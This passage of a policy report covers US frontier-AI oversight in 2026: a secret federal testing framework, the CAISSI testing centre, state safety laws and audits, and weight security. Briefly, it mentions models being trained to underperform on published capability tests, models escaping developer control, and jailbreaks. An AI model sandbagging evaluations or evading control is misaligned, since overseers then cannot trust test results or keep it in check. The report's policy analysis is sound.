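### Why a developer might join

Developers have some reasons to participate. The Congressional Research Service expects participation to bring closer security collaboration with defence and civilian agencies, and a developer might prefer to learn about a serious flaw from the NSA before it harms someone. Participating developers also have a say in who becomes a trusted partner.

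The drawbacks of government testing mostly concern confidentiality. Government testers may ask about a model's design, training data and earlier test results. The order provides for the protection of confidential information and intellectual property, but leaves the details to the framework. If several developers take part, federal systems will hold sensitive material about many of the country's best models, which makes those systems a more attractive target for spies.

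Ropes & Gray, a law firm, advised its clients to examine the terms before opting in. It also warned that a voluntary scheme can become the standard of care once most of the industry has joined, so that a company that stays out faces informal pressure and damage to its reputation. This pressure could make the scheme more effective, but it would also leave companies with an obligation whose limits are not defined in law.

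### The finished framework that nobody has published

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later the White House announced that it had finalised the framework. It did not release the document, the measures testers would use or the date companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

Some of this secrecy follows from the order, which called for a classified benchmark, but the rest was a choice. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmark and the threshold are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft, but on 10 September CBS News found that the White House still had not released the text.

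The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The two sides reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote to the nonprofit, declining to produce key documents. The act exempts properly classified records, which could cover the benchmark, but the government needs a different exemption to withhold an unclassified framework. The framework was still unpublished in early December, as far as public reporting shows.

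Outsiders don't know which developers have joined, how many models the NSA has designated or how many days of access it usually gets. They also can't tell whether a developer that claims to have followed the framework has done so. A smaller developer that wants to take part can't look up the terms, though three of its largest competitors have seen them in draft.

### The objections to secrecy, and the reply

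Hickok, who heads research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects that the order doesn't provide for an unclassified summary to Congress or a role for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Researchers and journalists can't learn where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently. She contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where agencies publish criteria and leave records that courts and independent experts can eventually review.

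Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model will count as covered, because the criteria are classified. Developers and the public also cannot comment on the criteria, as they typically could when the government sets a standard. Foreign developers have a further reason to hesitate, since their own governments may object if they give a model to an American intelligence service.

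The argument against publishing the benchmark is that it would help adversaries. Hickok concedes that secrecy keeps them from working out which attacks the government can detect. A published test also becomes less reliable, because models can learn its questions in training. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, gave this reason for keeping test data private. Because the benchmark tests for dangerous abilities, a developer that wanted to avoid designation could also train its model to do badly on the published tasks.

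These are good reasons to hide the questions, and perhaps the threshold too. They don't explain why the administration won't release the unclassified terms or say how many models it has examined. An attacker would learn very little from that number. The administration could also withhold details from the public but share them with Congress, whose intelligence committees regularly receive classified briefings. An annual report with a classified annex would address most of Hickok's objection without revealing the test.

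### A proposal for outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different problem. The NSA helps write the test and then decides who has passed it, and nobody outside the process is responsible for catching its errors. The Treasury and CISA also help write the test, but CISA can only advise on the result, and the order mentions no role for the Treasury in that decision.

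If the benchmark misses a skill, a dangerous model goes to partners before the government has examined it. If it overstates a skill, a developer may disclose valuable secrets unnecessarily.

The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These nonprofits, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work for a government sponsor under long-term contracts. They have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies that the order names. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. An assessor would examine the evidence, but cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud computing services for its own use in a similar way.

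These centres would be less independent of the government, because many depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. A centre might hesitate to tell its sponsor that the sponsor's benchmark is poor. The extra step would also take time, and the developer may have offered only a week or two. Even so, a second group of specialists would probably find mistakes that the first had missed. The proposal also keeps the benchmark classified, so the argument about adversaries doesn't apply.

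### CAISSI's agreements and powers

The Biden administration founded the Commerce Department's centre as the US AI Safety Institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, oversaw the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and left in February 2025, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

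According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models for hidden weaknesses and malign influence. The centre is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so the same small office looks for faults in American models and defends their makers abroad.

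ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reported that the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements allow joint research and testing before and after release. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives. Soon after the announcement, the White House told the centre to remove it from its website while officials finished the executive order. Removing the announcement doesn't by itself cancel the agreements, and the centre has continued to test models.

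The centre can't compel a developer to hand over a model or make anyone act on its findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observes that nobody in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to listen to the centre. Its staff are widely respected and include Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment. Yet when its own parent department, Commerce, blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre's findings apparently had little effect on the decision, though it seems to have run tests only days earlier.

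### What the centre has published, and the halt in June

The centre used to share some of its results. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart published the results of their joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It later evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to stop issuing public assessments while agencies put the new order into effect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. Colleagues saw the instruction as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model testing. Some were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group tasks that the centre was already doing. OpenAI supported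 the centre in talks with the administration. Analysts thought developers might worry that security officials would judge their models risky and slow their release.

Members of both parties objected. In a letter released on 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible, arguing that publishing more would help American developers compete (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, demanded the reasons for the halt and complained that the centre would not publish its findings on the manipulation of content by Chinese AI (Khanna, 2026).

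The centre has not stopped publishing research entirely, although the Associated Press reported in November that it had stopped. In July it released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a Chinese open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The centre judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable model of that kind at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of an OpenAI model from December 2025, and its hacking ability matched that of an Anthropic model from February 2026. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist hijacking and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) better than other Chinese open-weight models, but NIST (2026) cautioned that users who run such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

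After its latest name change, the centre also published practices, listed on NIST's news page, for responding to incidents during training and testing. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark it had developed with the centre, containing 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they typically answered half of the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67% correctly. The company was more surprised that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous, and that they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

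DualChem is useful and covers a danger that the NSA's benchmark leaves out. But Americans can't learn from a benchmark and a report on a Chinese model whether the centre found anything alarming in the newest model from OpenAI or Anthropic. That is the information that customers, legislators and rival researchers most need from a government tester. The stated reason for the halt also no longer applies, since the administration declared the framework finished in August.

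### Directors, money and the White House

The centre has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left within a few months. The Associated Press says he resigned, while Khanna's letter cites public reports that the White House forced him out. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director.

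The American centre's budget is $10 million a year, and the British government gives its AI Security Institute about eight times as much, according to the Associated Press. Transformer estimated in July that the British institute had almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. Britain therefore spends far more on examining frontier models, although most of the leading developers are based in the United States.

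In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could politicise decisions on anything from cybersecurity to biological weapons and soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

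The critics have the better evidence so far, because White House officials had already stopped the centre's public assessments in June. The hopeful reading still deserves some weight, since the centre had little influence when it was further from the White House, and testing does no good if decision-makers ignore the results. A bigger budget or a published report criticising an important American model would support that reading. Either way, the lack of written terms is a problem. Staff can't point to a limit on what the White House may ask of them, and Congress can't easily find out what the White House has asked.

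### Other federal tests, and the British institute

The Accord makes the centre's purpose less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if the largest companies hire their own evaluators. Unlike those evaluators, government testers don't depend on developers' fees, and they can ask questions that a private company cannot legally write down.

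The need for government testing is clearest with nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret by law and a developer can't easily judge whether its model has given away something dangerous. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for this risk. In August 2025 Anthropic described a tool the two had built to distinguish dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. This work also depends on the developer's cooperation.

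A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 also directs the Energy Department to work with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and industry on the security of advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service thinks this work could include joint testing. The Commerce Department's centre also has an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI systems at the point of purchase. An agency can refuse to buy a system that performs badly, but the developer may still sell it to other customers.

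Some of the most informative government findings on American models have come from Britain. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that Britain's AI Security Institute found, and none that the American centre found. The American centre may have found some without making them public, so the cards are better evidence of what each body has disclosed than of how well it tests. The British institute has no direct regulatory power either, and it relies on developers for access. But it works closely with other parts of the British government, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

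Americans benefit from the British institute's work but aren't entitled to it. The institute answers to British ministers, who set its priorities and budget. Congress can summon the head of CAISI to explain a missed danger, but it can't compel a British official to testify.

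## State laws: published safety plans, outside audits and fines

Most of the binding rules on frontier developers come from three states. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in two stages, on that day and a year later. Each requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and each lets the state's attorney general seek a fine from a company that doesn't. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. In September 2026 California added two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, but the state doesn't require any developer to hire one.

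| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Enforcer and maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Attorney General: $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
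| RAISE Act (New York) | Same thresholds | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Attorney General: $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same thresholds | As in California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly outside audit | Attorney General: same amounts as New York | 1 January 2027 for the disclosure statement; 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |
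| SB 813 (California) | Auditors who want a state designation | Show expertise and independence; report to the state every year | Government Operations Agency: loss of the designation | 1 January 2027; the agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria |
| AB 1405 (California) | Anyone who offers or conducts a "covered AI audit" | Register with the state; follow rules on independence | Government Operations Agency: removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General | 1 January 2029 for the ban on unregistered auditors |

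### Who has to comply

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Biden's 2023 order used the same threshold. SB 53 also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a developer can't easily stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois copied both thresholds.

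A company can exceed the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold, for example a start-up with rich investors and few customers. It must still publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But in all three states the clause on fines of $1 million or more covers only large frontier developers, so the attorney general can't use that clause to fine the start-up for ignoring these duties.

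Computing power is also an imperfect guide to danger, because a developer may build an equally capable model with less of it. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more legislation. The state's Department of Technology must make its first yearly recommendations on updating the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether anyone besides the developer can verify that the law covers a model.

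The three laws address a narrow set of risks. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or escaped the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. A model that gives thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time, would fall outside the definition.

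### How SB 53 makes a company's own plan binding

SB 53 requires a developer to write its own framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights and the management of risks from internal use. The law doesn't specify which tests to run or how safe a model must be.

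The company must review the framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company that changed a commitment in its statutory framework, as Anthropic changed its promise to pause, would have to justify the change publicly but wouldn't need anyone's consent.

Developers must also publish a report on every new or substantially modified model by the day they release it. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card is enough if it contains this information. Publishing the card late, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, could now lead to a fine if the model is above the computing threshold.

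Every three months, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They can choose another reasonable schedule without the state's agreement, but in New York and Illinois the state has to agree. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. A state emergency office now receives by law a kind of information that federal testers get only if developers volunteer it. The word "any" weakens the requirement, because a company only has to pass on the assessments it makes, and its duty to make them depends on what its framework says.

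The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance, fails to report a serious incident, or doesn't follow its own safety framework. The duty to follow the framework is the most important part of the law, because until 2026 a developer that broke its framework mainly risked embarrassment.

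### A skipped test and a vague promise

A developer's framework might say outside biologists will test every new model before release to see whether it could help someone make a dangerous virus. Suppose the biologists are late, a competitor is about to launch, and the company releases its model without the tests. The company has broken its own framework, and California can seek a fine of up to $1 million. If its system card says the biologists did test the model, the company has also made a false statement, which is a separate violation.

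A second developer writes in its framework only that it "considers biological risk and consults outside experts where appropriate". It releases a model with the same abilities and consults nobody. The Attorney General would struggle to prove a violation, because the company can say it considered the risk and didn't think outside help was appropriate. The public is in the same danger either way, but the company that promised more is the one that could be fined.

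SB 53 therefore gives company lawyers a reason to take firm commitments out of a framework. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves slightly less room for this because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the act. The office can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask for more if the published frameworks lack detail, but it has no express power to set a minimum level of safety.

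The arguments for self-policing, that fixed technical rules go out of date quickly and that developers know their own models best, support California's design. Publication also lets researchers and customers compare frameworks, so a company that promises very little may have to explain why. This modest form of regulation works best on companies that already have serious frameworks, because it makes those frameworks harder to ignore under pressure. It has much less effect on companies that never took the problem seriously.

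OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from the document that shows how it complies with California's SB 53. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that SB 53 doesn't apply to that document. The Attorney General could reply that the law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. He could also argue that the promise was a misleading statement about how OpenAI manages such risk, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

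The law covers conduct before release, because a framework must address risks from internal use, so it is relevant to events like the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test. To prove that OpenAI had violated its framework, the Attorney General would need to find a precaution that OpenAI promised in the framework but didn't take. The breach alone wouldn't be enough.

### Employees as a source of evidence

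SB 53 doesn't set up inspections, so the state depends heavily on what companies publish and what their employees report. Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents may report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager. They must have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them.

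Large developers must also provide an internal channel for reporting problems anonymously. The person who makes a report gets monthly updates on the company's investigation. Officers and directors receive the reports at least every quarter, except for any report in which they are accused. Directors who have received a report will find it harder to claim later that nobody told the board. The channel could help with the problem described earlier at OpenAI, where staff reportedly raised security concerns that the company ignored.

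An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees, which makes this one of the few parts of SB 53 that a private person can enforce. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must meet a demanding standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The section doesn't cover an engineer outside the safety teams who notices a skipped test, though California's general whistleblower law may. Illinois has similar protections against retaliation and also requires an internal reporting channel. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

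### No state approves releases

None of these laws lets a state approve a model before release or block one that it considers dangerous. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report on a new model by the day of release, but it gives the state no waiting period in which to read the report. A developer could publish alarming results and release the model at the same time, and it would still comply if its framework allowed the release.

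New York's RAISE Act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and needn't include anything about the model's safety. The requirement resembles a licence, but the act doesn't let the office reject a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. The text of Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains nearly the same clause, with yearly renewal.

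### The Illinois audit, step by step

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first law in the country to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law firm notes that California and New York only require a developer's framework to describe how it uses third parties, which is a policy the company sets for itself.

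From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first counts as large if that is later, a developer must hire an auditor every year. The process has four steps:

1. The developer chooses the auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the result.
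2. The auditor examines whether the developer has met the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. For security it may insist that the auditor read the material on company premises, and it may restrict copying and note-taking.
3. The auditor writes a signed report. It states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures and recommends improvements. It also assesses the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority to apply the framework, and discloses the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.
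4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management agency.

The last step is a clear improvement on the White House Accord, under which the public may never see an auditor's findings. A company that skips the Illinois audit can also be fined. An unfavourable report carries no penalty in itself, but if it shows that the company ignored its framework, the Attorney General can use it to start building a case.

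Redactions could weaken this considerably. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the bill allows the same redactions in the version they see. A separate clause keeps any unredacted report the state holds out of public records, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes. The bill doesn't specify how officials would get one if the developer objected.

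The auditor checks whether the developer complied with its framework and doesn't have to judge whether the framework's promises were adequate, so the developer that promised to consult experts "where appropriate" could still receive a clean report. The assessment of internal controls may be more valuable. An auditor who asks who can stop a release, and then asks that person when they last did, could learn something that comparing documents would miss.

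SB 315 doesn't give a reason for the 2028 start for audits. It was probably chosen because the duty to have a framework under Illinois law begins the same day, so auditors would have had nothing to check against before then. Latham & Watkins also expects few auditors to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The delay gives both groups time to learn, but developers could release frontier models for two more years before the first audit report under Illinois law.

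### California's rules for auditors

SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with how to judge the quality of auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and AB 1405 became law the same day.

SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria and set up a way to suspend or remove an organisation. An applicant must describe the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff and is free from control by the companies it would assess. As in Illinois, a designated organisation may accept a fee from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

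The scheme is voluntary, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also describes it that way. The statute expressly states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit as a condition of operating in California. An audit could still help a developer in court, which might be reason enough to pay for one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

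AB 1405 sets mandatory rules for auditors. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry, due by 1 January 2029, after which nobody may offer or conduct a covered audit without registering. SB 813 defines such an audit as one that checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Under AB 1405, auditors may not seek a job with a client while auditing it, and must turn down an audit if a financial, business or employment relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Members of the public can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate and remove an auditor from the registry. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the requirements.

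Illinois requires frontier developers to be audited but has few rules about the auditor's other business with the client, while California has written rules for auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to hire them. A developer could satisfy Illinois by choosing an auditor that California has designated, which would give the public more reason to trust the result. Neither state requires this, and the first Illinois audits may begin before California has designated any auditors.

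### Fines and enforcement so far

Until New York's and Illinois's laws take effect, only California can fine a developer under a frontier AI statute, and only its Attorney General can bring the case. A researcher who discovers that a developer skipped a promised test can report it but can't sue to enforce the framework rules in California's law, SB 53. New York's and Illinois's laws also rule out private lawsuits over violations.

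From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General to report each year on the complaints received from employees. These reports will be the first official account of how the law works in practice, though only a partial one. Both will be anonymous and aggregated, so a reader may learn how many complaints there were but probably not which developer they concerned.

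The fines are small for the companies that might pay them. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that counts as large, and the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois is less than 0.6%. A developer that expects to earn far more than the fine by launching a month early could choose to break the law and pay. The total might be higher if a court counted each skipped test as a separate violation, but the statutes don't explain how to count violations. A lawsuit would probably worry a developer more than the fine, because the state could demand internal documents and question executives under oath.

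### The federal attempt to displace state laws

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from making their own AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving part of the money in BEAD, a federal programme for expanding internet access.

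The order can't cancel a state law by itself. Article VI of the Constitution gives supremacy over state law to the Constitution, treaties and acts of Congress, along with rules that agencies issue under those acts. To override a state law, the president would need a power granted by the Constitution or a statute, as Truman did to seize the steel mills. Congress had just declined, in a Senate vote, to suspend state AI laws.

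The task force therefore has to persuade judges, perhaps by arguing that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or with the Constitution. Against SB 53, for example, its lawyers might say that California is regulating business in other states, or that compulsory safety reports violate a company's freedom of speech. California could answer that it treats local and outside developers alike and that states have long required companies to disclose facts about their products. A court would have to consider each statute separately, so a federal victory over one wouldn't automatically invalidate the others.

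The funding condition, by contrast, lets a state keep its law if it gives up the money. Losing the money may matter more to a poor rural state than to California. Whether the administration may impose such a condition depends on what Congress allowed when it created the programme.

Trump's order didn't stop the states most determined to act. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after the order, and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois and California followed with new laws later that year. The threat of a lawsuit may have discouraged legislators elsewhere, but it is hard to count bills that were never introduced.

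SB 53 also gives the federal government a way around it, because the act doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If the Pentagon bought a model under terms that required secrecy about its abilities, the developer might not have to publish what California would otherwise require. A general preference for secrecy wouldn't be enough.

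### One set of rules or many

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argues that differing state rules are expensive. In November 2025, its chief economist estimated that displacing state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue, on the assumption that companies would adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimated savings depend on the association's own assumptions. The economist also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

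Those figures cover state AI laws of every kind, so they are of little use for judging frontier safety laws. When the association published its estimate, only California had a frontier safety law. Three states now have one, and the laws were written to match. Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments to meet most of Illinois's requirements. The main differences are the audit, the disclosure statements, the deadlines for reporting incidents and an Illinois rule that large developers publish some information in a machine-readable format.

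The industry has a better argument about who gets to decide. A developer can't easily build one model for Illinois and another for Ohio, so it will tend to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have already created a national standard in practice. People in the other 47 states had no vote on the laws behind it. The rules may also diverge as New York's office writes regulations and other legislatures add their own requirements. That seems more likely after November, when, as Lau and colleagues report, Democrats took full control of six more state governments.

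The governors of California and Illinois defend state action by pointing to the lack of a federal law. When Newsom signed SB 53, he defended California's role "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports. Capitol News Illinois quotes Pritzker as saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but that many of them are captive to special interests. This is a good answer to the complaint that states are acting alone, but it doesn't settle whether they should keep their own rules if Congress passes a law.

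Illinois's statute lets a developer follow federal requirements instead of the state's if the state emergency management agency finds them at least substantially equivalent, including on incident reports and independent audits. California and New York allow this only for incident reporting. A company could then satisfy Illinois by complying with a single set of federal rules, which is much of what the industry says it wants. Executive Order 14409 wouldn't qualify, because its testing scheme is voluntary and includes no audits.

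## Security against theft and misuse

State laws require large developers to describe how they protect their models, but none specifies how strong the protection must be. Security covers three tasks: stopping thieves from copying the weights, stopping customers from using the model to do harm, and keeping the model inside its test environment. Success at one does little for the others. For example, a company could fully protect its weights from theft and still sell a criminal gang access to the model.

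| Task | Who does it | What binds them | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing theft of the weights | The developer | Its own published framework, which California can enforce | Mostly the developer; outside auditors from 2028 under Illinois law |
| Preventing misuse by customers | The developer, sometimes with the government helping to choose early users | The framework | Evaluators and government testers, if the developer invites them |
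| Containing the model during tests | The developer or a contractor | The framework, and the contract between the two | Whoever the contract names |

### Protecting the weights

If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer can't take the copy back, and it can't monitor how the thief uses the model because the copy runs on other computers. The thief can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

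In 2024 RAND, a research institute that often works for the US government, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines a scale of five levels for this kind of security. The first should stop an amateur, and the fifth should withstand a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. Google's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a level on this scale for each dangerous capability. Anthropic has its own standard. When it introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it aimed to stop most attackers but didn't claim to stop the most sophisticated state-backed ones.

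RAND concluded that defending weights against the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. Those states have the strongest reasons to steal a frontier model. When a company publishes a security level, readers learn its target but have to trust the company about whether it has met it. Developers have a good reason to keep the details secret, since a full description of their defences would help thieves. A confidential inspection would avoid that problem, but no federal law requires one.

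The opening section of Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. But the tasks in section 2 concern government systems, software flaws and hiring. None of them sets a security standard for developers or offers to test their defences, though the Energy Department's work with industry under the memorandum of 5 June could lead to such help.

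### Whether export controls cover weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which included an export control on model weights. The Commerce Department later announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinded it and removed the export control category for weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

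The new rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, describes it as a way to stop foreign companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting the chips remotely. The rule could make stolen weights less useful, because a thief needs many advanced chips to run a frontier model for many users, but it doesn't require developers to protect the weights.

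Commerce can still try to control a particular model by letter, as it did in June 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the letter targeted the models themselves and didn't identify which controlled items they might produce. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) adds that export law was designed for things that cross borders, but the weights of a model like Mythos stay in the United States while customers abroad use it through the cloud.

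Commerce withdrew the requirement less than three weeks after imposing it. So export controls no longer cover weights as a category, and the power to control a named model depends on a disputed reading of the law. Even a clear rule would mainly limit who a developer may give its weights to, and would do little to prevent theft.

### Staged access

To limit misuse, developers can release a model's riskiest functions in stages. Vetted organisations that defend important software get the full version first, and the public gets a restricted version, usually later. A model that can find security flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. If a bank's software supplier can use the model for two months before criminals have anything similar, the supplier can repair many of the flaws the criminals would have found.

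Anthropic made separate versions of a model for different users. It first limited Mythos to a group of key partners "to secure the world's most critical software", according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. It then made Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, for the public. OpenAI instead reserved GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions for a small group of testers.

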